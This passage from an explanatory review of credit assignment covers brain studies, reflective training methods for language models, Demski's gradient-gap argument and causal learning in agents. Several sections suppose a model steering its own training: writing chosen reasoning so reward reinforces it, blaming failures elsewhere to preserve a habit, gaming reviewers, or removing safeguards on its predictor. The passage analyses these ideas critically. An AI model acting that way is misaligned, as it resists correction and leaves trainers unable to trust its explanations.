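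In a second experiment, every reward arrived after a random delay of up to three trials. The researchers told participants in some blocks that the reward came from their current choice, and in others that it came from a choice one or two trials back. Participants credited whichever choice the instructions led them to believe had caused the reward, even though the instructions were false.

Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, looked for the brain activity that links a delayed outcome to its cause. Twenty people chose between two abstract shapes, each of which led to one of two gift cards with a probability that drifted over time. In the direct condition, the gift card appeared a few seconds after the choice. In the indirect condition, participants made another choice first, so each gift card resulted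 from the choice before last. Participants mostly credited the correct choice in both conditions, though less precisely in the indirect one.

The researchers trained a classifier to identify the responsible choice from brain scans taken when the gift card appeared. In the direct condition, it could do so from activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In the indirect condition, it found no significant signal anywhere. However, the lateral frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the choice whose outcome was still to come. The clearer that signal was, the more clearly the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented the choice when its outcome arrived.

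These results are correlations in a small sample. Because the participants already knew which choice caused which outcome, the study shows how the brain may retrieve a known cause but does not address how it identifies an unknown one.

In the study that Moran summarizes in *Model-Based Inference of the Past Guides Model-Free Credit Assignment*, each picture opened its own sequence of rooms in a castle, and some rooms held rewards. Sometimes participants chose a pair of pictures, and the computer secretly used one of them. Participants could infer which one from the rooms that opened. They gave more credit to the picture they inferred, even in their model-free learning, which simply repeats rewarded choices. Learners can therefore use a model of the task to infer what happened in the past, and this inference can guide model-free learning.

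This inference may reduce learning about what the learner sees directly. Moran, Dayan and Dolan (2021), in *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*, taught 40 people which animal and which vegetable each of four characters liked. Choosing a character produced both favorites in turn, and each could come with a £1 coin. On some trials, a curtain hid the first favorite, so participants could identify it only after seeing the second. They learned less about the visible favorite than about the one they had to infer, although the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

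### Lessons stored as text

Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) is an early example of reflective credit assignment for language models. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong, and the next prompt includes that explanation. The weights never change, so the explanation affects the model only while it stays in the prompt.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use reflection to rewrite a system's standing instructions. The system may contain several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that writes the final answer. Each round has four steps:

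1. The program picks a version of the system from a pool of those that did best on at least one validation task.
2. It runs that version on a small batch of tasks and records the reasoning, the tool calls and any messages from the evaluator, such as compiler errors.
3. A language model reads this record, attributes the successes and failures to parts of one prompt, and rewrites that prompt.
4. The program runs the new version on the same batch. If the score improves, the new version joins the pool and runs on the validation tasks.

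One system answers questions using two searches. The prompt for the second search was originally a one-line request for a query. The rewritten prompt included an explanation that the first search often covers only one part of the question. For example, if the question was about a wider region and the first search returned the population of a small parish, the second query should name the region.

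Agrawal and colleagues compared the method with GRPO, which changed the weights of the same model, Qwen3-8B, over 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
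| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA used most of its attempts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to reach its best prompts. The prompts written for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, so a large part of their content is about the tasks rather than one model's quirks.

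GEPA had one advantage in this comparison because it could read the evaluator's messages, while GRPO received only a score. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of reflection from the benefit of richer feedback. GRPO's win on AIME may also reflect a limit of changing only the prompt, which can list the facts a model should look for but may help less with a skill that takes practice.

### Training on the model's own corrections

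Other methods use the explanation to change the model's weights, so that the model no longer needs it in the prompt. They build on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information in its prompt.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have a model answer a question, read a critique and write a revised answer. They then train the model to give the revised answer when it sees only the original question. Each revised answer gets the advantage

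A = reward of the revised answer − mean reward of the first answers

The choice of baseline affects whether correct revisions are reinforced. Suppose 20% of first answers and 95% of revised answers are right, and the model writes eight of each. If the baseline were the mean reward of the revised answers, as in GRPO, there would be no update when all eight revisions were right, which happens 66% of the time. With the mean reward of the first answers as the baseline, each correct revision gets an advantage of about 0.8.

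A second method trains the model to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave it no critiques in the final test. They also tested Feedback Descent, which changes only text.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Feedback Descent | Training on revised answers | Training to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
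| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 5.5% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The text-only method did not improve results on the puzzles, although it beat GRPO on one of two creative-writing tests. Training on revised answers worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a statement of only whether the answer was correct. The critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge.

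Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use no larger model and don't ask for a revised answer. Their method, SDPO, goes back over the answer the model already wrote and calculates how likely each token would have been if the model had seen the feedback first:

credit for token t = log [π(token t | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token t | question, earlier tokens)]

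In one example, the model writes a Python function that counts from 1 to n, with an upper limit of "n + 1", and the feedback is "Don't include n." Once the feedback is in the prompt, "+ 1" is no longer likely, while the probabilities of most other tokens barely change. If the probability of "+ 1" fell from 0.9 to 0.09, its credit would be log(0.09/0.9), or about −2.3. A token whose probability didn't change would get 0. GRPO would penalize every token in the function equally.

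On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. A variant that gave every token in an answer the same average credit also beat GRPO, but by less, so both the richer feedback and the finer credit helped.

SDPO can also work without written feedback by showing the model one of its own successful answers to the same question. After five hours of training, it beat GRPO in seven of ten comparisons on science questions and tool use. It depends on a capable model, and it did worse than GRPO with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

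A harder test used nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Unlike a pass/fail reward, error messages give the model something to learn from before its first success. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts. Keeping past feedback in the prompt, as text-only methods do, succeeded in 35.6%, possibly because the prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts. These figures come from very few problems, and the researchers had dropped any that no method could solve.

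*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in such methods. Imitating the better-informed teacher doesn't guarantee that reward rises steadily. Crediting each token separately based on the text so far, as SDPO does, can also miss how an early decision affects the rest of the answer. If a model commits to a poor plan in its first sentence, much of the blame may fall on later steps. The paper's method, DistIL, accounts for these later effects and comes with a proof of steady improvement.

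### Asking a reviewer which thoughts to reinforce

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal posted online, would use other language models to decide which parts of a model's written reasoning to reinforce. A model solves a problem and gets a reward if the answer is right. The reviewing models then divide its reasoning into steps and argue about which ones contributed to the answer. Training either rewards only the useful steps or uses a version of the reasoning with the useless steps removed.

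The reviewers see the model's written reasoning but not its internal state. The post argues that honest reasoning therefore helps the model learn faster, because the reviewers can credit the right steps when the text shows how the model really reached its answer.

Nobody has shown that this approach works. The post calls the idea theoretical and describes a plan to start with mathematical word problems, but it reports no results. Its argument also assumes that reviewers notice when they can't follow the real process, but a convincing rationalization would lead them to confidently credit the wrong steps.

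The post also argues that a model can't benefit from gaming the reviewers, because they only divide up a reward that the task has already determined. This is true only if the total reward is fixed. If every token in a useful step gets the full reward, as one version seems to suggest, labeling twice as many tokens useful doubles the total.

Even when the total credit is fixed, how it is divided determines which habits become stronger. If reviewers are impressed by phrases such as "the key insight is", they give those phrases credit that should go to the steps that solved the problem. The phrases then become more common, as spurious features introduced by the reviewers.

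### When the explanation is wrong

GEPA tests each rewritten prompt to guard against bad explanations, but a prompt can easily pass a small test by luck. If a batch has three questions and the model gets each right half the time, a change with no effect raises the score 34% of the time. GEPA has to rely on the larger validation set to reject such changes.

A real improvement doesn't prove the explanation either, because prompts can affect scores for unexpected reasons. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's scores. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions cut its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended its responses with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number, so a reader looking for mathematical errors would have missed the cause.

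Any reviewer of a model's written reasoning is limited by how often that reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this by giving models hints and checking whether their reasoning mentioned them. For the more worrying hints, including one that the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access, a Claude model's reasoning mentioned the hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so detail is a poor sign of honesty.

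*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* (2026) describes tests that corrupt one reasoning step and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. In three model families, steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of the reasoning had little effect on the answer or made it worse. A reviewer who mistook a clear closing argument for the decisive step would often reinforce text that contributed little or nothing.

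These tests don't measure how often a model correctly diagnoses its own failures. The SDPO experiments measure this indirectly, by how often the model solves a problem after reading the feedback. On the hardest problems, its success rate immediately after feedback was usually below 1%, and on 78% of them it was exactly 0. SDPO eventually solved many of these problems anyway, so a diagnosis that is far from complete can still produce useful weight updates.

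The same experiments show how a judge can share the learner's biases. When Hübotter and colleagues included the model's original attempt in the teacher's prompt, the teacher's answers led to the same program output as that attempt 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% without it. The trained model's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%. Having its first answer in the prompt apparently made the model less likely to try something else.

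SDPO also can't correct a bias that the feedback doesn't affect. If a model favors jargon and an error message doesn't change that preference, the jargon is equally probable with and without the message, so it gets no credit or blame. The bias remains, although a lucky success doesn't reinforce it.

*Deliberative Credit Assignment* proposes using separate reviewers for this reason and training only on judgements they agree on. Agreement helps if the reviewers' errors are independent. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested shared a bias against wordy solutions, so they could have agreed on a wrong judgement.

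### Learners that influence their own credit

Turner gives an extreme example of how a learner might steer its own training. A kidnapper ties someone to a chair and stimulates the reward centers of their brain to turn them into an addict. Turner argues that if the captive vividly imagines saving a puppy at that moment, the reward should strengthen altruism, because the brain can only credit thoughts that actually occurred. The captive would have to fool their brain's credit assignment, which Turner doubts people can do. Turner thinks an AI, however, could probably build exceptions into its own learning process.

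Turner also uses a milder version in everyday life. When a friend praises one of Turner's essays, Turner thinks about the careful work behind it, hoping the pleasure will reinforce careful work rather than seeking that friend's approval. Turner describes this as a hunch. One commenter objected that the kidnapping trick requires the learner to detach its thoughts from reality whenever an unwanted reward arrives. It could work if such rewards were rare and predictable, but a learner that did it all the time would be useless.

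Part of Turner's idea applies directly to language models, because reward reinforces their written reasoning as well as their answers. Suppose a model would give the same answer whether it first wrote "this will help the user" or "this will score well". If the model understood its training, it could always write the first sentence, and reward would then never reinforce the text of the second.

The trick has limits in a neural network. The update makes the reasoning more likely in the situation where the model wrote it. A captive network that imagined puppies would learn to imagine puppies when it is captive, and might not become more altruistic elsewhere. The gradient also changes hidden computations, so writing a good reason may not protect the goal behind it.

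Reflective methods could give a learner more direct influence over its training, because its explanation determines what changes. A model trying to preserve a habit could blame its failures on something else. With SDPO, it would only have to stay as committed to the habit after reading the feedback as it was before. The studies of GEPA and SDPO didn't test for this. Trainers could check a suspicious explanation by repeating the attempt without the step the model blamed, but each check would require new attempts.

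## The argument that learning to act requires a predictive model

Most methods that assign credit more precisely than REINFORCE rely on predictions, such as a critic's forecast, a simulator's replay, or a language model's guess about what went wrong. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* that any system that learns to act needs a source of predictions. He called the central part of the argument intuitive and conjectural.

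The essay is about online learning, in which an agent acts and learns in one continuous stream of experience and can't go back to try something else. Its argument has five steps:

1. To learn, a system needs an update, a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.
2. A system that learns to predict gets an update from every observation. It knows which prediction was wrong, and the observation shows which way to correct it.
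3. A system that learns to act does not get an update from a reward, which shows neither which action earned it nor what another action would have earned.
4. A learner without updates of its own has to get them from something that has them.
5. Learning to act therefore requires predictions, at least of expected reward. The agent must either learn them or have them built in.

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the forecast should have been higher. But an agent that turns left and gets a reward of 5 should turn left less often if turning right would have earned 8, and more often if turning right would have earned 2. The agent's experience is the same in both cases, even if it knows which action earned the reward. Demski calls this difference between learning to predict and learning to act the "gradient gap".

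### Hidden models in model-free learning

Demski argues that even model-free methods, the apparent counterexamples, each rely on something that serves as a model. Many of them run a policy thousands of times in a simulator. He calls this "100% cheating", because the simulator is a good model of the environment even if the learning algorithm treats it as a black box.

The argument applies to some methods more than others. According to *PEGASUS* (2013), most policy-search methods assume that the learner can either run whole trajectories or try actions from any situation it chooses. Trying actions from a chosen situation usually requires a simulator, but a real robot can run trajectories without one.

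Dividing experience into episodes also assumes that the rewards in one episode don't depend on the actions in another. This is reasonable for chess, where every game starts from the same position. An animal can't divide its experience this way, because today's meal may depend on something it did last month. Even a lifetime isn't an episode for evolution, since parents and grandparents can have fewer offspring but help them reproduce more successfully.

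Actor-critic methods don't need episodes, but their critic learns to predict expected reward. Demski concludes that a learner needs either an assumption that ties rewards to actions or a model from which it can work out the connection.

### AIXI and Optimal Direct Policy Search

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is the standard ideal of model-based learning, though no computer could run it. AIXI gives a weight to every computable environment, shifts weight towards those that predicted its observations well, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. Demski wanted to know whether model-free learning has an equivalent ideal.

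The candidate he considers is Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (ODPS). Unlike AIXI, which assumes that the environment is computable, ODPS searches for the best computable policy without modelling the environment. It works through a list of all programs in rounds. In each round, it tests the first N programs for E episodes each, with a limit on computing time, and then uses the best one for X episodes. All these numbers grow without limit, but E grows faster than N, and X grows faster than N × E. The estimates of each program's reward therefore become reliable, and the share of episodes spent on testing shrinks towards zero. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the average reward approaches that of the best computable policy.

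Demski calls the algorithm "incredibly dumb" compared with AIXI, and the paper's experiment shows how much trial and error it needs. The agent moves through a grid of 48 positions to a goal, sees one bit at each, and chooses between two actions. The best policy depends only on the last three bits and is number 128 on the list, so it enters the search in round 13. By the paper's formulas, taking natural logarithms, that round tests 130 policies for 35 episodes each and then uses the best for 428,750 episodes. The number of possible policies grows from 256 with three bits to about 4.3 billion with five. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber don't claim the method is practical, and they expect model-based approaches to do better on most complex tasks in the long run.

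Demski describes ODPS as using longer and longer episodes. In the paper, the number of episodes per policy grows instead, and every episode must end by itself within a limited expected time. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber equate this condition with ergodicity, which roughly means that the environment keeps returning to the same situations. Demski is therefore right that ODPS needs ergodicity, while the definition of AIXI does not.

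However, AIXI's model doesn't guarantee good behavior in every environment. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that an AIXI-type agent eventually acts optimally in certain ergodic environments, so this guarantee relies on recurrence too. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a proof that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, is guaranteed to eventually come close to the best possible value in every environment. An agent that wrongly expects an option to be bad may never try it.

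Demski prefers another system by Schmidhuber, in which the policy itself decides when to evaluate recent changes. If the average reward since a change is below the agent's lifetime average, the agent undoes the change. The system requires neither episodes nor ergodicity. But if rewards keep falling for reasons outside the agent's control, it will undo good changes along with bad ones.

### Rules that paid each other

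An early attempt to assign credit inside a learner shows why Demski worries about doing it without reliable predictions. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on classifier systems, in which many simple rules compete to act. When messages from the environment or from other rules match a rule's conditions, the rule can fire and post its own message. Each rule has a strength that works like money.

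In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) describes how rules pass strength to one another. Rules whose conditions are met bid a fraction of their strength, and the highest bidders fire. Each winner transfers its bid to the rules whose messages activated it. When a reward arrives, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

Suppose every rule bids a tenth of its strength. Rule A opens a door and posts a message. Rule B fires if the door is open and it has received a message, then collects a reward of 10. B's strength settles at 100, where it gives up 10 and receives 10 each time. A receives the 10 that B gives up, so A's strength also settles at 100, and A gets credit for making the reward possible.

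We can now add a parasite, rule P, which fires whenever A does and posts a message that B also accepts, but does nothing to the door. B splits what it passes back between A and P, so each gets 5 and settles at a strength of 50. P gains strength without contributing anything, just as a spurious feature gains weight by accompanying a relevant one.

Holland argued that a parasite like this would go broke. If P fires while the door is closed, B can't fire, and P loses its bid. The argument works only if P sometimes fires without A, and Holland set aside the case in which they fire together.

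Baum and Durdanovic (2000) also point out, in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, that because active rules share the reward, a rule can gain by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action harms the system. Some researchers stopped rewarding individual rules and instead evolved whole sets of rules according to their total performance, an approach called the Pittsburgh style.

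Baum and Durdanovic instead corrected the economy's rules. Their system auctions the whole world to one program at a time. Each program simulates its own actions and bids up to its estimate of what the resulting situation is worth. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and collects any reward plus the next winning bid. Because the world has only one owner at a time, a parasite like P can't collect a share of another program's sale.

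The system learned to solve almost all randomly generated block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could solve problems with stacks of at most 8. When Baum and Durdanovic chose winners at random in proportion to their bids, as some classifier systems do, the system never solved problems with stacks higher than 6.

This success fits Demski's argument because the bids predict value and the programs simulate their actions before bidding. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum describes the market price in an earlier version of the system as learning to estimate future reward.

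### A predictor that reward cannot change

Demski wants to shield prediction from reward because of parasites. In an actor-critic learner, a policy that could change the critic's forecasts could earn credit by inflating them, without obtaining more reward. The safe arrangement is to train the predictor only for accuracy and then train the policy on the predictor's forecasts.

Demski finds this two-part learner unsatisfying because it needs two learning procedures, and keeping them separate also blocks useful influences. A predictor with limited computing power should concentrate on what matters for the agent's goals, but letting the goals influence the predictor risks corrupting it. Demski also doubts that the design is stable, because an agent that can change itself might remove the separation in pursuit of its goals and so destroy what allowed it to learn.

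One reader replied that a predictor can be a tool, like a pocket calculator, and needn't share the agent's goals. Demski broadly agreed with the reader that goals have some influence on beliefs but can't easily corrupt them. He added that a predictor can account for what the rest of the agent is trying to do if it has information about it.

Baum and Durdanovic's economy offers some evidence that predictions can stay useful without a separate learner trained only for accuracy. The same profits and losses select both the programs' actions and their bids, but clear ownership and conservation of money keep the bids useful as predictions.

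### Updates that are right on average

The best reply to Demski's third step is that REINFORCE's updates only have to be right on average, and the policy gradient theorem shows that they are.

In the example with rewards of 5 for left and 8 for right, suppose the agent chooses at random and has no baseline. Turning left changes the weight for left by 5 × 1/2, and turning right changes it by −8 × 1/2. The average is −0.75, which is exactly the gradient, even though every left turn made left more likely. The agent's random choices provide the comparison, so it doesn't need a model to predict what the other turn would have earned.

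*Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) treats REINFORCE and actor-critic methods as examples of this approach. It also proves that one version, which uses a learned value function, converges to a locally optimal policy, but REINFORCE works without a learned value function.

Demski accepts that the theorem eases the problem, but he replies that the errors cancel only if the agent gets into the same situation many times. He argues that in the real world this could take until the heat death of the universe.

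A reader suggested a version of REINFORCE without episodes, which credits all earlier actions whenever a reward arrives but gives less credit to older ones. The reader doubted that anyone could prove much about it, but Baxter and Bartlett (2011), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, analyze a method of this kind. The learner keeps a running total for each weight,

z ← βz + ∇log π(a|s)

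and estimates the gradient by averaging reward × z. The factor β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly credit fades. *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) points out that this takes only a single run and no knowledge of how the environment works.

Baxter and Bartlett prove that the estimate approaches a value close to the true gradient of average reward if 1/(1 − β) exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting situation keeps affecting which situations are likely later. The proof assumes that each policy leads to a single long-run distribution of situations, so Demski's suspicion about ergodicity was correct for this method.

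A long mixing time also increases the number of steps needed for a precise estimate. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2025) gives the variance of a related estimate after T steps as proportional to 1/[T(1 − β)]. If β is raised from 0.99 to 0.999999 to allow for a mixing time of nearly a million steps instead of nearly a hundred, the same precision takes 10,000 times as many steps.

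Demski at first regarded the fading credit as a crude built-in model in which recent actions matter more. Aberdeen and Baxter likewise say that it "reflects the assumption that rewards are more likely to be generated by recent actions". Demski changed his mind in the comments, reasoning that undeserved blame and credit should cancel in the long run. He therefore thought the discount was better understood as a measure of how much the agent cares about distant rewards. He conceded that, on this view, REINFORCE plausibly closes the gradient gap without a restrictive model, although it might still depend on ergodicity.

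Both readings have some merit. The update improves the discounted reward from the situations the agent currently visits, which suits an agent that cares less about the distant future. But it doesn't account for how a new policy would change which situations the agent visits. Baxter and Bartlett show that when this change is included, the expected discounted reward over the long run is the average reward times 1/(1 − β). By that measure, discounting doesn't change the goal, and the fading credit only introduces error.

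### Evolution

Demski treats evolution as an exception because it learns policies directly from success. A genome's reproductive success determines whether it becomes more common, and nothing has to predict that success. He doesn't think an AI can simply do the same, because in artificial evolution someone has to provide the direction by deciding which candidates reproduce. An animal can't use evolution's feedback to learn during its own life either, since natural selection works through death and reproduction.

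A reader asked why a good reward function couldn't decide which candidates reproduce. Demski replied that evolution tests many different genomes in each generation. To do the same, an agent would have to try several actions at every step and see the result of each, which he thought would require a model.

Learning to act does not always require a predictive model. GRPO, for example, compares answers that a language model has written to the same question, without predicting what an unwritten answer would have earned. However, trainers must be able to repeat the situation, which is easy with a mathematics problem and much harder with a business decision.

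### How much of the argument survives

REINFORCE, GRPO and ODPS all learn to act without a learned predictor, so the claim that this is impossible is false. In the comments, Demski came to agree that two-part learners may be better only in degree.

A weaker claim, that learning without a model is possible but too slow, is true of ODPS for all but the simplest policies, and of REINFORCE when effects are small or long delayed. But the comparison with the heat death of the universe overstates the problem if it means that whole states of the world must recur. A language model can learn from mathematics problems that it sees only once, because the weights it changes on one problem also affect its answers to others. Only the features that the policy responds to must recur, although sharing weights across problems also lets spurious features gain influence.

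The most defensible claim is that learning requires assumptions that act as a model. The table lists the main assumption behind each method and what the method learns to predict.

| Method | Main assumption | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with episodes | Actions affect rewards only within their own episode | Nothing |
| GRPO | Trainers can repeat the same question | Nothing |
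| REINFORCE with fading credit | The environment forgets the past quickly enough | Nothing |
| ODPS | Every episode ends, whatever the policy | Nothing |
| AIQI | The correct predictor is among those it considers | Its own future reward |
| AIXI | The true environment is among those it considers | Observations and rewards |

But not all of these assumptions are models in the usual sense. An episode boundary, for example, limits which actions can get credit for a reward, but it can't predict what a different action would have earned.

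Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, comes close to the model-free equivalent of AIXI that Demski was looking for. It considers many possible predictors of its own future reward and shifts weight towards those that have been accurate. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove, without assuming episodes or ergodicity, that AIQI eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best possible value.

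AIQI shows that a general learner does not have to predict its observations, but it still fits Demski's fifth step because it predicts reward. It also needs a "grain of truth", meaning that one of its candidate predictors must be correct, including about the agent's own future behavior. Demski had hoped to avoid assumptions of this kind. AIQI's guarantee applies only in the limit and allows little exploration. For the agent to come within 0.1 of the best value on a scale from 0 to 1, with a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's settings allow at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average.

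An agent without a model of the environment is also at a disadvantage when it learns from another agent's behavior. If a suitable policy exists, AIXI can learn to act optimally from records of that behavior. AIQI, which has no such model, may instead learn how good each action is when the other agent makes all the later choices. For example, it would undervalue picking up a key if the other agent never used keys.

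Demski's essay ends with a more speculative claim about myopia, the tendency of a system to ignore some consequences of its actions. For example, an agent trained in separate episodes has no incentive to influence rewards in later ones. Demski conjectures that models always produce some form of myopia. If learning to act also always requires a model, no learning method would reward an agent for taking all the consequences of its actions into account. He writes, "I'm not saying I believe this with high probability."

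## How much causal structure reward-trained agents learn

Demski's argument concerns what an agent needs in order to learn, and does not settle what an agent knows once reward has made it competent. The agent may know only which action earns reward in each situation, or it may also know how its environment works. Two theorems and several experiments suggest that some agents learn a good deal about their environment, though not always the part that would stop them from following a spurious feature.

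### What acting reveals

An agent that chooses its own actions gets evidence that a passive observer lacks. Observational data are records of what happens when no one intervenes, and interventional data are records of what happens after someone sets a variable. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with exercise, age and heart health in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*.

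Suppose exercise does nothing for the heart, but 80% of young people exercise and only 20% of old people do. Suppose also that 90% of young people have healthy hearts, compared with 50% of old people. If the two age groups are equally large, 82% of people who exercise have healthy hearts, compared with 58% of those who don't. An experimenter who assigned exercise by tossing a coin would find healthy hearts in 70% of people who exercise and 70% of those who don't, because exercise would no longer depend on age.

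A spectator who knows everyone's age can get the same answer by comparing people of the same age and then averaging over ages:

P(H | do(E)) = Σ P(H | E, A) P(A)

Here do(E) means that someone sets the level of exercise instead of observing it. If the records leave out age, collecting more records won't help, just as more records could not reveal the server's hidden mode in Zhang's example.

Sampling actions from a policy amounts to a small experiment at every step. In a given situation, only the policy's probabilities and chance decide whether the agent goes left or right, so a difference in average reward afterwards reflects the effect of the action. But the experiment covers only what the agent's actions can change, and they can't change the positions of the coin and the end of the level.

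An agent whose actions always change two things at once can't tell which of them matters. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a task with a door and a light that indicates the door's state. Only the door affects the reward, but a learner that relies on correlation is likely to treat the light as a cause too. To learn whether the light matters, it would have to change the light without changing the door.

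Some causal questions remain open even after every possible experiment, because causal models can agree about the results of interventions and still disagree about counterfactuals (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, 2026). For example, if half the patients who take a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those who don't take it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would not have recovered and prevent the other half from recovering. This matters for counterfactual credit, which depends on what would have happened in the same episode if the agent had acted differently.

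### Training an agent to find causes

Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether reward alone can teach an agent to work out causes. They used meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network with memory trains on many small problems and so learns a procedure for solving new ones.

Each problem had five variables, and the agent could see only four of them. A variable could raise, lower or have no effect on each later one, which allows 59,049 causal graphs. In the interventional version, the agent had four steps in which it could set a variable to 5 and watch the others. The environment then set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent picked a variable and received its value as the reward.

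An agent that picks at random earns −1.25 on average, and one that only avoids the variable forced to −5 earns 0. To earn more, the agent has to know how that variable affects the others. If X raises Y and the environment forces Y down to −5, X stays near 0. A learner that knows only the correlation would expect X to be about −2.5, because a low Y usually comes with a low X when neither is forced.

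After training, Dasgupta and colleagues fixed the agents' weights and tested them on 408 graphs unlike any in the training set. The agents could choose informative interventions, draw causal conclusions from passive observations, and predict what a different intervention would have done. They were trained with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm that was not designed for causal reasoning. The tasks encouraged causal reasoning because each episode had a new graph, so no fixed correlation would keep earning reward. The tasks were also much simpler than most environments, with only a few variables, which the agent could set exactly.

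A learner may even pick up a way of experimenting by watching. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that systems that learn from recorded data and can act only at test time could acquire strategies for finding and using causes, particularly when explanations accompanied the data. Similarly, someone who watches an electrician switch off circuits one at a time could later find a fault in another building. The electrician's records include the results of interventions, which records of undisturbed events would lack. According to the paper, active learning can be substantially more effective, and confounding, as with age and exercise, remains a problem for passive learners.

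### Doing well when the environment changes

These experiments show that agents can learn causal structure. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that under certain conditions they must have learned it.

The causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its causes. A change to the environment applies a function to the value of one or more variables, such as fixing a variable at 3, adding 2 to it, or swapping yes and no. The agent must also handle random mixtures of such changes. It is told which change has occurred but can't retrain. It does well if its expected reward after every change is within δ of the best achievable.

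For almost all tasks of this kind, such an agent's choices determine the causal model of all the variables that influence the reward. When δ is 0, the model is exact. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to do well under these changes.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor earns 1 for correctly saying whether a patient is ill and 0 for a wrong answer. An examiner tells the doctor that the patient has had contact with a germ with probability q, and that otherwise a vaccine has ruled out the disease. If contact causes the disease 80% of the time, the chance of illness is 0.8q, so a perfect doctor switches from "healthy" to "ill" when q passes 0.625, where that chance reaches 0.5.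 The examiner, who sees only the switch, can recover the 80% by dividing 0.5 by 0.625. If the doctor can earn up to 0.1 less on average than a perfect doctor, the switch may come anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69, and the examiner's estimate will lie between 73% and 89%.

The examiner can repeat this for patients without contact to find out whether contact makes any difference. Richens and Everitt tested their method in simulation on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes/no variables. The more regret they allowed the agent, the less accurate the recovered models became.

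The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the variables behind the reward, as in diagnosis, so it does not apply directly to games. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequential tasks in which actions affect those variables.

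The robustness requirement is harder to relax. The agent has to cope with changes to all the relevant variables, including ones it can't see. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that a simple reward may not be enough. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them.

### Reading a model from an agent's choices

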